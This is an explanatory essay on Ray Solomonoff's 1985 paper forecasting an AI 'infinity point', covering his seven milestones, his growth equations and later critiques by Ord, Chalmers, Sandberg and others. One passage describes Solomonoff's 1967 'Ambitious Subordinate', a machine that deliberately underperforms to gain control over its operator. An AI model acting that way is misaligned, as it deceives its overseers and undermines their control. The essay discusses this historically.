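# Ray Solomonoff's 1985 "infinity point" prediction of accelerating AI progress

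## What did Solomonoff's 1985 paper predict, and what worried him?

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, a five-page paper in the June 1985 issue of the journal *Human Systems Management*, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) imagined artificial intelligence (AI) good enough to work as a computer scientist. Such machines would help make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers would make more of the machines affordable. A pair of equations for this loop gives an infinitely large research community after a finite number of years, at a date Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He expected the equations to fail before that date, but thought that a hundredfold growth on the way there was very likely. Most of the paper is about the steps that would have to come first and the trouble that people would have with so much new science at once.

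Writers usually cite the paper as an early version of the idea of a technological singularity, a supposed future point when technological change becomes too fast or strange for people to foresee. Ray Solomonoff's widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), describes it the same way in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago. In 1956 he was one of about ten people, by the count in the *IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter* (2011), who attended the summer meeting at Dartmouth College for which John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence". His main achievement, algorithmic probability, dates from 1960. It defines the probability of a string of symbols as the chance that a general-purpose computer, fed random input, would print it, so strings that a short program can produce are more likely. In 1970, after the military stopped funding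 civilian science, he formed a one-man company called Oxbridge Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He worked for most of his life without a regular academic post, and the 1985 paper carries the company's address.

AI in 1985 was not the kind Solomonoff had hoped for. The programs that sold were expert systems, which hold many facts and rules about one narrow field, such as medical diagnosis or mineral prospecting. Probability, the basis of all his work, was out of favour. According to the programme note of a 1985 workshop, quoted by Grace Solomonoff, all but one of the speakers on a panel at the main American AI conference in 1984 had thought probability either misguided or inadequate for handling uncertainty. The workshop was a protest against that panel, and Solomonoff, who gave a paper there, called it a guerrilla workshop. Also in 1985, he complained that too few people were working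 on general theory, but he was one of those few and may not have been impartial.

### The seven milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones in AI's development, lettered A to G. Milestone A is the Dartmouth meeting, which he took as the start of the modern phase of AI. The other six were still in the future in 1985.

Milestone B is a general theory of problem solving. Solomonoff used "problem solving" broadly, to include anything we would call creative or insightful in a person. The theory would have to cover how a machine learns from data and from its experience with earlier problems, how it devises and tests new concepts, and how it stores information in a useful form. It would also have to cover how to run all of this on existing computers or on new kinds designed for the purpose. He thought reaching it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely.

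Milestone C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already tried to get their General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general theory of AI, to improve its own methods, but they could not. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several problem areas, but he had not been able to get it to produce good rules of thumb for its own operation.

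Milestone D is a computer that can read almost any English text and store most of the content in a form that helps it solve its usual problems. Solomonoff thought this would have to involve learning, because a word's meaning changes with context, grossly or subtly, and programming all those changes by hand looked too arduous for a person to do well. He preferred to start the machine on very simple sentences and move up, as a child does. Databases around the world already held an enormous amount of text, and with useful access to it, a machine could grow very rapidly in its ability to solve problems. He thought C and D might follow B by as little as five or ten years.

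Milestone E, "only a few years more", is a machine with near-human general problem-solving ability in the areas for which its makers design it, presumably mathematics, science and industry. Solomonoff had large uses in mind for such machines as they got faster, including predicting weather, running space programmes, and providing food and shelter for billions of people. He also noted that the first very intelligent machine costs a lot to train but the next costs very little, because its owner can copy the contents of memory across, and this matters a great deal for the rest of the forecast.

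Milestone F is a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers actually move computer science forward. He thought ten thousand copies of the Milestone E machine would come close to matching them. Building the copies should not take much more than ten years, with hardware costs halving about every four years and the artificial computer scientists helping. Milestone G is a machine with many times the community's capacity, and according to the equations it would arrive about eleven years after F.

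Solomonoff called B the most critical bottleneck, partly because the commercial success of expert systems had drawn bright graduate students away from theory and into industrial applications. He could name only a handful of promising efforts, including Lenat's programs, a project by Simon and two colleagues on how scientists discover laws, Marvin Minsky's picture of the brain as many small problem solvers, and Solomonoff's own work on training machines with carefully ordered sequences of problems.

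But he also considered whether one could skip Milestone B. Japan's "fifth generation" computer project aimed to put a large number of expert systems into one very large, very fast machine, and he conceded that this might produce something superficially like Milestone E without a general theory. He had doubts because expert systems simulate parts of the conscious mind, while the unconscious mind does much of the more interesting work. This would not be a problem if the unconscious mind works the same way as the conscious mind, but if it works differently, as he said many people suspected, expert systems would run into serious limits.

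I think this is a fair argument against expert systems and a weaker one for the necessity of B.

Solomonoff granted that one need not know how the unconscious works to emulate it, so a machine could reach E by another route before anyone has a theory to explain it.

### Adding up the intervals

Solomonoff gave intervals rather than calendar years. The years in this table come from adding those intervals to 1985, with "a few years" read as three.

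| Milestone | Solomonoff's interval | Derived years, B in 1 to 50 years | Derived years, B in 2 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | from 1985 | 1986–2035 | 1987–2010 |
| C and D | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| E | a few years after C and D | 1994–2048 | 1995–2023 |
| F | about 10 years after E | 2004–2058 | 2005–2033 |
| G | about 11 years after F | 2015–2069 | 2016–2044 |

Readers are most likely to see the range 2022 to 2076, which appears at the top of the online transcription of the paper. This range is also derived. The transcriber took "a few years" to mean ten, which moves the dates in the last three rows of the table seven years later.

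The late end of either range deserves little weight. Solomonoff was guessing at the fast case when he wrote that C and D might take "as little as" five or ten years after B, and he set no upper limit on any step except B. Of the 54 years between the earliest and latest dates for G, 49 come from uncertainty about when somebody would find a general theory (B). His estimates of hardware cost separately give a single date of about 2036, at the end of an eleven-year stretch that starts forty years after 1985.

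Solomonoff was bolder two decades later, when he lectured at AI@50, the fiftieth-anniversary conference at Dartmouth in July 2006. According to the summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he hesitated to name a date for the singularity but said he would be "much surprised if it took as much as 20 years". He believed by then that machine learning was understood well enough for it to happen, so he seems to have stopped regarding theory as the obstacle. He compared predicting what would come afterwards to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang.

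### A century of inventions in one year

The subtitle of the 1985 paper is "Reflections on social effects", and the effect that worried Solomonoff most was the speed of change. He asked how a scientific community 100 times as large as the existing one would affect everybody else. The previous hundred years had brought relativity and quantum mechanics, cars and aircraft, space travel, nuclear power, the hydrogen bomb, the laser and the computer. He wrote that a person might need years to take in just one of them. If they had all arrived in a single year, the result would have been what he called "future shock", the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time.

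The single year comes from dividing a century of work by 100, because the research community would be 100 times as large. This assumes that discoveries increase in proportion to the number of researchers, which they may not. Several of the things on his list also needed factories, test sites and public money, and adding researchers does not increase those at the same rate. But his worry would still apply at a tenth of the pace, since a century of inventions would then arrive in a decade.

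Solomonoff observed that new technologies had usually entered the culture slowly, giving people time to adjust the technology and their way of living to each other. Even so, people had often done badly, and he gave nuclear energy as an example. Its military use had been expensive and hard to control, and he judged that it had achieved neither military goals nor security of any sort. Nuclear power in the United States had cost much more than anyone expected. People had many years to think about how best to use the technology in both cases, so there was little reason to expect them to do better with only months.

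### Machines that explain and machines that predict

Solomonoff's answer was to turn the machines on the problem they had created, and he saw at least two ways to do it.

Solomonoff expected Milestone B to bring a much better understanding of the human mind, which should allow people to get their machines to explain each new technology in terms a human can follow. If a technology turned out to be beyond human understanding, he wrote, "man would be foolish indeed to use it in any way". This rule would have people turn down useful inventions solely because nobody could understand them. He did not discuss who would enforce it or what would happen if one country followed it and another did not.

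The other way was prediction, since people can understand a technology without knowing what will come of using it. Solomonoff thought people choose their courses of action relatively blindly, led more by what they want than by how likely different futures are. Very intelligent machines could help by predicting the results of social action. This was close to his life's work, a theory of how to predict, and he listed five limits on what such predictions could do.

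Two of these problems apply to every prediction about the real world. The model behind a forecast may not be the best possible, since a slightly longer search might always have found a much better one. Computing capacity is also limited. At Milestone G, better models and far more computing power to apply them would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

A prediction can change what it predicts, and Solomonoff thought this limit was very important for social forecasts. He described two forms of it but didn't work through a case, so an example of each follows.

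Take a bridge that backs up for 40 minutes every morning if nobody warns the drivers. Suppose that each minute of delay in the published forecast persuades enough of them to stay away to shorten the real delay by a minute. A forecast of 40 minutes empties the bridge, and a forecast of no delay fills it. The forecast is self-denying: a forecaster who can announce only the full jam or a clear road will be wrong either way. (A forecaster who can announce any number does have a way out, because a forecast of 20 minutes produces a delay of 20 minutes. Solomonoff wrote only that there "may" be no correct public prediction, and the hedge is right.)

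A forecast can also cause what it predicts. Suppose a bank keeps a fifth of its deposits in cash and has lent out the rest. If a trusted forecaster announces that the bank will fail by Friday, depositors rush to withdraw their money and it fails. If the forecaster announces that the bank is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Either forecast would be self-fulfilling, or "self-conforming" in Solomonoff's word, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between them. In his own, starker example, many people would be hurt under one prediction and no one under the other. He proposed giving the predictor "ethical guidelines" for the choice, or having a human intermediary decide which prediction to publish. But whoever chooses the bank forecast also decides whether the bank survives. That is a good deal of power, and Solomonoff discusses it only briefly.

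Quantum mechanics sets another limit. Solomonoff said only that this limit somewhat resembles the self-modifying kind, presumably because measuring a particle disturbs it, much as publishing a forecast affects the public.

The last limit is that the people asking can bias the answer, either by feeding the predictor selected data until it gives the answer they think they want or in some other way. Giving the machine independent access to all available information would make this harder but would not prevent it, because people can also bias the answer unintentionally through how the question defines its terms. For example, a city that asks which of two motorways will cut travel times most has excluded a railway from the possible answers.

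Within these limits Solomonoff expected much better predictions than ever before. He was less sure that anyone would use them wisely.

### What the paper leaves out

The danger Solomonoff described in his 1985 paper comes from people, who have too little time to understand the technology they have and a poor record of choosing well. The machines in his account do as their owners ask, and he does not discuss human extinction or machines that escape human control. Even his list of limits includes only people biasing the machine, not the possibility that the machine might bias what it tells people.

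It is unclear why Solomonoff left that possibility out, although he had written about it eighteen years earlier. Dowe (2013), in the memorial volume *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, points to a section on "The Problem of the Ambitious Subordinate" in a 1967 report by Solomonoff. The subordinate is a very intelligent machine that may, for instance, deliberately perform below its ability in order to gain control over its operator. The report's abstract also mentions a proposed remedy. Solomonoff wrote in the report that "the realization of artificial intelligence will be a sudden occurrence", and urged that a large number of people think hard about the problems before they arose. Both of his 1985 remedies depend on machines that explain and predict honestly, which an ambitious subordinate would not do.

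His concern about the risks began even earlier. Grace Solomonoff recounts that in his junior year at Chicago, he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines. Nobody responded. In 2006, when the Dartmouth student newspaper interviewed him at the anniversary conference, he again raised a danger from how people might use technology. He said he often thought about a dark side of technology that could make weapons easier to produce. He hoped people would manage such dangers and that AI would help solve hard problems like curing cancer or AIDS.

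## How does the calculation reach infinity?

Solomonoff derives his hundredfold research community using a short piece of calculus with two variables. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, with the initial human community counted as 1. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The calculation begins when machines can do a computer scientist's work and somebody starts buying them at a steady rate.

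The first equation describes the buying:

dc/dt = Rx

R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. At R = 1, one year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human research community at starting prices. If a dollar later buys twice as much computing, the same budget adds researchers twice as fast. The equation has no term for machines wearing out or for their running costs.

The second describes what the researchers do:

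d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side is the proportional growth rate of x, roughly its percentage growth per year. If c stays at 1, x grows exponentially, as it had been doing for decades. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years at this rate, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. In general, the cost halves in 4/c years, so it halves in two years once the machines match the human community and c is 2.

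The calculation reaches infinity only because it combines the two equations. With x constant, the first gives a straight line, and with c constant, the second gives an ordinary exponential.

### Where the square comes from

In a year x grows by Acx and c grows by Rx. Dividing one by the other cancels the x, so each unit added to c raises x by Ac/R. Adding this up from c = 1 gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

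and putting that back into the first equation gives the one that Solomonoff printed:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The calculation reaches infinity because of the c². In exponential growth, the yearly increase is proportional to c, so the percentage growth and the doubling time stay constant. In this equation, the increase is proportional to c² once c is large, so the percentage growth is proportional to c. A community twice the size grows at twice the percentage rate, and its next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and near the end the curve is very close to c = 2/(A(T − t)), where T is the date of the infinity.

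### How long it takes

The equation reaches infinity for any positive R, however small. Solomonoff printed three times, and one can check them by integrating 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Writing a for A/2 and k for R − a, the answer is

T = (π/2 − arctan √(a/k)) / √(ak)

as long as R is larger than a. For smaller budgets, such as R = 0.01, a logarithm takes the place of the arctangent.

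| R | Printed time to infinity | Exact time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The printed times are all about a tenth of a year too late. Solomonoff did not give his method, but he may have calculated the curve in small steps. That would explain the error, because each step uses the speed at its start and so falls behind a curve that is speeding up. The difference does not affect the argument, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* repeats the printed figures.

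The wait depends only weakly on the budget. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. With a very small budget, most of the wait is for machines to get cheaper, so each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time the human community alone takes to bring the price down tenfold.

Here is the course of growth at R = 0.1, the case that Solomonoff used for his forecast:

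| Size of community (c) | Years from start | Computing per dollar (x) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | about 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 8,700 | about 15 days |
| infinite | 11.0 | infinite | zero |

The first doubling takes nearly half of the eleven years. After five years, an observer would see a community not quite twice its original size and might reasonably conclude that nothing dramatic was happening. Growing from 10 to 100 times the original size takes about a year, and growing from 100 to 1,000 times would take 38 days.

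### The hardware dates

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the whole computer science community, would then have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in forty years, so the ten thousand machines would cost about $100 million in 2025. (The same arithmetic gives about $300,000 for one machine in 2005, in line with the "several hundred thousand dollars" he gave for that date.) Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community each year, so R is 0.1 and the infinity point comes eleven years later, near 2036. Solomonoff did not name 2025 or 2036 but wrote "forty years from now" and "about 11 more years".

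The dates account only for hardware and assume that good enough software exists by 2025. If the software were late, the infinity point would be delayed by less time than the software was. For example, if the software arrived 13 years late, hardware prices would have fallen tenfold in the meantime, so $10 million a year would correspond to R = 1. Infinity would follow four and a half years later, near 2043, which is only about seven years later than if the software had arrived on time.

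After the paper's final corrections, Solomonoff added a note called "Afterthoughts" raising two doubts about these numbers. One was that he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a human-equivalent machine by a factor of 3 to 10. If the price halved every four years, it would take another 6 to 13 years to fall to $100 million, which would move the 2036 date to between 2042 and 2049. Someone who bought in 2025 at ten times the price would have R = 0.01 and reach the infinity point around 2046.

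His other afterthought has the opposite effect. He might have overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least the same factor, "and probably much more". Two scientists working separately get about twice as much done as one, and far more if they communicate very well. But people communicate mainly through speech, a very narrow channel, and have poor access to any part of each other's thinking that they can't put into words. The parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other in full detail, so a machine with n times the capacity should do much more than n times the science. He gave no figure for the extra gain and didn't change the equations.

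### Infinity as a warning sign

Solomonoff expected his equations to fail before the infinity point because infinities in science usually indicate that the equations have broken down. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to continue progress for "several more orders of magnitude", but admitted that beyond that he had only a faith based on past performance.

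He called growth of at least 100 times in those eleven years "very likely". In his equations, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing when c reaches 100 as at the start, when it already buys a thousand times as much as in 1985. That is almost nine million times the 1985 figure, an increase of seven orders of magnitude. "Several" could mean seven, but his estimate more likely depended in part on technologies that nobody had found yet.

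Some economists rule out growth equations of this kind because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as marking the limits of where a theory applies. A growth model could likewise fit well for years before some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

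That seems right as a defence of the method, but it doesn't help much with the hundredfold claim, because so much of the growth comes late. If the equations fail after 9.8 years, they have already given tenfold growth, but to give a hundredfold they must still hold when costs are halving about every two weeks. *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall 2013), a chapter of the memorial volume that Dowe edited, lists some of the obstacles, including building chip-making equipment and moving raw materials and finished machines. Any one of these would become a bottleneck if everything else sped up.

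Hall also objects that the model uses up infinite physical resources in finite time. He reasons that if each new round of machines requires the same outlay and the rounds come ever faster, total spending becomes infinite. Solomonoff's equations avoid this problem because they fix spending per year rather than per round, so total spending up to the infinity point is about $110 million. But they also imply, no more plausibly, that the last few dollars buy unlimited computing.

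### What if each improvement is harder than the last?

The second equation takes for granted that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. It also takes for granted that the thousandth halving of cost is no harder than the first. Economists who study growth usually relax both assumptions, with two exponents from a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Adapted to Solomonoff's case, the equation becomes

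d(ln x)/dt = A·c^λ·x^(−β)

Here λ (lambda) measures crowding. At λ = 1 doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, while at λ = 0.5 it raises output by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate work. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas become to find. At β = 0 they get no harder, and at β = 1 each doubling of x halves the rate of progress a given community can manage. Solomonoff's own equation has λ = 1 and β = 0.

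Dividing one equation by the other again gives x^β dx = (A/R) c^λ dc, so for large c, x grows in proportion to c raised to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). Since dc/dt is R times x, the community's growth rate is proportional to the same power of c. c reaches infinity in finite time only if that power is greater than 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, it is slower than exponential. Solomonoff's values give a power of 2, hence the c².

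In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) finds the same threshold for AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Getting machines to do the research is therefore not enough for an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow from machines able to design better machines. They add that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort, so β = 0 is hard to defend.

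A larger β delays the hundredfold growth even when the calculation still reaches infinity. The next table keeps λ = 1 and R = 0.1, and every case begins with costs halving in four years.

| β | Years until c = 100 | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 36 | never |
| 2 | 81 | never |

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives odds of about 65 per cent that feedback through better chip technology, the nearest modern equivalent of Solomonoff's loop, would sustain accelerating progress by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include a second loop that Solomonoff left out, in which higher output pays for more research. Solomonoff holds annual spending, R, fixed at $10 million, although the owners of AI equivalent to ten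 thousand computer scientists would presumably have more to spend. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

c may also not measure the right thing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which enough researchers of any quality can replace a very good one, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This objection applies less to Solomonoff than to most, since he assumes copies of a machine that is already near human level in science, and his afterthought favours one larger mind over many separate ones. In the new equation, that afterthought amounts to a guess that λ could exceed 1. But if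 the first machines are mediocre scientists, ten thousand copies may not match the output of a research community.

### How fast can one generation build the next?

Even if λ is greater than β, Ord has another reason to doubt the infinity. Solomonoff's equations are continuous, so a machine's discovery immediately makes computers cheaper, and spending at that same moment buys the cheaper computers. In reality, improvement comes in steps, because a system has to design its successor, and somebody has to build or train it, before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time.

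Each step adds a finite improvement, so progress can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit before it. That is impossible if every step takes at least some minimum time, however short. The steps must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that their total length is finite, a requirement Ord calls the Zeno condition. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it because they add up to two years. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The improvements must also add up to an unlimited total, though each can be tiny. If the steps shrink too slowly, progress stays finite at every date, no matter how large the improvements are or how fast they grow from one step to the next.

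Late in the run of Solomonoff's model, each halving of cost takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many halvings fit into a finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero in practice. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fall, settle into a fast exponential when they stop falling, and eventually level off.

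Suppose such a floor is added to Solomonoff's equations, so that the cost of computing can never halve in less than a year. Nothing changes for the first 8.1 years, until c reaches 4. After that x doubles every year, the infinity disappears, and c reaches 100 after 13.7 years instead of 10.9. With a floor of two years, c reaches 100 after about 18.5 years. With a floor of four years, the machines do not speed up the fall in costs at all, and the community still grows a hundredfold in about 30 years, only because $10 million buys more machines each year.

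The calculation can produce hundredfold growth without the infinity, or even the feedback, but not in eleven years. The growth depends on computing getting cheaper. If prices had stopped falling when the buying began, it would have taken 990 years at $10 million a year.

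## Did Solomonoff anticipate Vinge, and do later writers describe him correctly?

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in print in January 1983, more than two years before Solomonoff published his equations in 1985. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which brought the word into wide use, followed in 1993. Solomonoff's new contribution was the mathematics, which several later writers have described wrongly.

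### Who came first

The idea of machines that build better machines goes back in fiction at least to John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) names as a forerunner in *The Singularity*. The word "singularity" came later. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, described accelerating technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Good's article on the intelligence explosion followed in 1965, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build his "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the century.

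Vinge connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His 900-word opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* is the earliest example of the term that the dictionary's contributors have found, and Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Chalmers also dates the term to 1983. Sandberg dates it to Vinge's 1993 essay, ten years too late.

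There is no sign that either man drew on the other. Solomonoff never uses the word "singularity" in the 1985 paper, and his four references are all to technical work on AI, none by Good or Vinge. None of the thirty sources Vinge lists in 1993 is by Solomonoff. When Vinge describes how the idea spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, where one might expect a mention of Solomonoff, he cites three works of fiction and his own *Omni* piece.

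Solomonoff did precede Vinge on the simpler idea that AI would arrive suddenly. He wrote this in his 1967 report, sixteen years before Vinge's *Omni* article but two years after Good.

### Were they predicting the same thing?

Solomonoff only partly anticipated Vinge. Vinge's singularity is mainly a limit on what people can foresee. In *Omni* he called it "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and he thought it already caused practical problems for science-fiction writers. In his view, anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

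Solomonoff expected almost the opposite in 1985. His very intelligent machines would predict the results of social action better than anyone had before, and his infinity marks the failure of a pair of equations, not of human foresight. (His Big Bang remark of 2006 is closer to Vinge.)

Solomonoff and Vinge also worried about different things. Vinge considered greater-than-human minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote in 1993, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is very close to Solomonoff's fear of a century of inventions arriving in a year. Solomonoff did expect machines much more intelligent than any person, but in the 1985 paper he worried about how much they would produce. Vinge worried about the machines themselves, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools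 of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

### What the equations added

In 1993 Vinge described a feedback loop in which progress would produce more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". But as Sandberg points out, the essay contains no quantitative model, and a loop of this kind may keep speeding up without reaching infinity at a finite date. Whether it reaches infinity depends on the exact form of the equations. Solomonoff gave equations, so readers can check whether his conclusion follows and see which assumption to dispute.

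Others had described growth that reaches infinity in finite time before Solomonoff. Sandberg's survey includes hyperbolic curves that researchers had been fitting to human population since 1960, and a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which a larger population improves technology and better technology supports a larger population. Solomonoff's contribution was to model a similar feedback loop in AI research, with a budget, a price for computing and a number of researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord places him in a "little-known earlier literature" by computer scientists, alongside Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. The models Ord cites from those two date from 1999 and later, at least fourteen years after Solomonoff's.

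### Faster researchers or more of them?

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, two processes that people often conflate. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors and run on them, so they finish the next design sooner. Either could happen without the other. Chalmers credits Solomonoff's 1985 paper with setting out the argument for a speed explosion, and adds in a footnote that Solomonoff also discusses the effects of a "population explosion", a rapid rise in the number of artificial AI researchers.

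Solomonoff's paper instead emphasizes the growth of a community. The community's size, c, is the quantity that goes to infinity, and it grows because people keep buying machines to add to it.

Directly after naming Solomonoff, Chalmers quotes what he calls a succinct version of the argument, from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the workers' subjective time. Once human-level AIs are doing the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

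Ord attributes this series to Solomonoff, with doublings in two years, one year and half a year and a singularity after four years. But the series isn't in the 1985 paper. Solomonoff assumed that costs halve every four years, not two, and none of the times to infinity he gave is four years. Ord's numbers match Yudkowsky's exactly. A reader of Chalmers could easily take Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's arguments for the same one, though Ord may have got his numbers some other way.

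The two models differ in mechanism as well as in starting figures. In Yudkowsky's series, the same researchers keep getting faster, and money plays no part, although in practice somebody would have to pay to move the AIs onto new computers. In Solomonoff's model, a machine already in the community stays as it is when prices fall, and only the next purchase benefits. If R is zero, there is no next purchase, so c stays at 1, the price of computing keeps halving every four years as before, and there is no explosion.

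The next table shows how long each doubling takes in Yudkowsky's account, where the researchers' speed doubles, and in Solomonoff's, where the size of the community doubles.

| Doubling | Yudkowsky | Solomonoff, R = 0.1 | Solomonoff, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 5.3 years | 0.9 years |
| Second | 1 year | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Fourth | 0.25 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
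| Total to infinity | 4 years | 11.0 years | 4.5 years |

With the smaller budget, Solomonoff's model soon behaves much like Yudkowsky's, with each doubling taking about half as long as the last. With the larger budget, the second doubling takes longer than the first. The budget buys one human community's worth of machines in the first eleven months, but the second doubling requires two more communities' worth, and prices have not yet fallen far enough to make up for that. Early growth in this case comes mostly from the budget, and the feedback becomes dominant only later.

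Still, there is a good case for Chalmers's reading. Solomonoff wrote that when the artificial community is as large as the human one, "the halving time itself will halve", which is the ever-faster design cycle of a speed explosion. An owner with twice the computing power can also run either two researchers at the old speed or one at double speed, and Solomonoff's c could count either as the same gain. If the owners spent their budget renting computers at current prices, the machine part of the community would grow in step with x, as speed does in Yudkowsky's version.

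The curves also end up with the same shape. Let s be the researchers' speed, and suppose that it doubles every four years at s = 1, to match Solomonoff's starting rate. A continuous version of Yudkowsky's argument is then

ds/dt = As²

which gives s = 1/(A(T − t)), where T is again the date of the infinity. Near the end, Solomonoff's c is close to 2/(A(T − t)), the same hyperbola at twice the height. So Chalmers's account is a fair simplification of the mathematics, although "population explosion" would have been the better label for the model and "speed explosion" the better one for the footnote.

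The label matters for the forecast because more researchers are not always as good as faster ones. In his 2010 blog post *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg argues that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten, since some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Speeding up the 1,000 people tenfold would avoid much of this problem, although their experiments might still take as long as before. When Solomonoff predicted a century of inventions in one year, he treated a community 100 times as large as if it were 100 times as fast. A real speed explosion would support that estimate better than his model does.

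Ord also misdescribes Solomonoff's model as having an explicit generation time that shrinks towards zero, and concludes that it would still reach infinity if improvement came in separate steps. That is true of Yudkowsky's series, but Solomonoff's equations are continuous and contain no generation time. Instead, the time for costs to halve shrinks. This is a doubling time, and Ord warns in the same article against confusing doubling times with generation times. The error doesn't affect Ord's general argument.

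### Did Solomonoff think hardware was enough?

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) cite Solomonoff, Moravec and Vinge as sources for an argument with two premises: that more processing power than the human brain has will become inexpensive within several decades, and that the software for human-level AI would then probably follow within two decades. They conclude that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. In his blog post about their talk, Sandberg again names Solomonoff but gives looser dates, ending in an intelligence explosion by 2070.

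The description fits Vinge, who wrote that he based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, but not Solomonoff, who never claimed that cheap hardware would lead to the software. Solomonoff thought hardware was necessary, since a machine that emulates the brain must have at least the brain's computing capacity. But he saw the missing theory as the main bottleneck, and his estimate for finding it does not depend on the price of computers. The closest he comes to the second premise is a remark that designing large parallel computers could give insight into how the brain works.

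The mistake matters because Shulman and Sandberg were writing about whether hardware or software holds AI back, and Solomonoff mostly thought software did. It is an understandable mistake, since his date of about 2036 rests on hardware prices alone and takes the software for granted. The conclusion also fits his intervals, which put a near-human machine somewhere between 1994 and 2048.

They could have cited Solomonoff in support of their own thesis that the intelligence explosion will be sharper if the software comes late. If human-level AI comes early, it will run on about the most expensive computer its builders can afford, leaving them little money for copies. If it comes late, hardware will be cheaper, and they can run many copies at once. In Solomonoff's equations too, late software means cheaper machines at the start and a shorter time to the infinity point.

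### Summaries and labels

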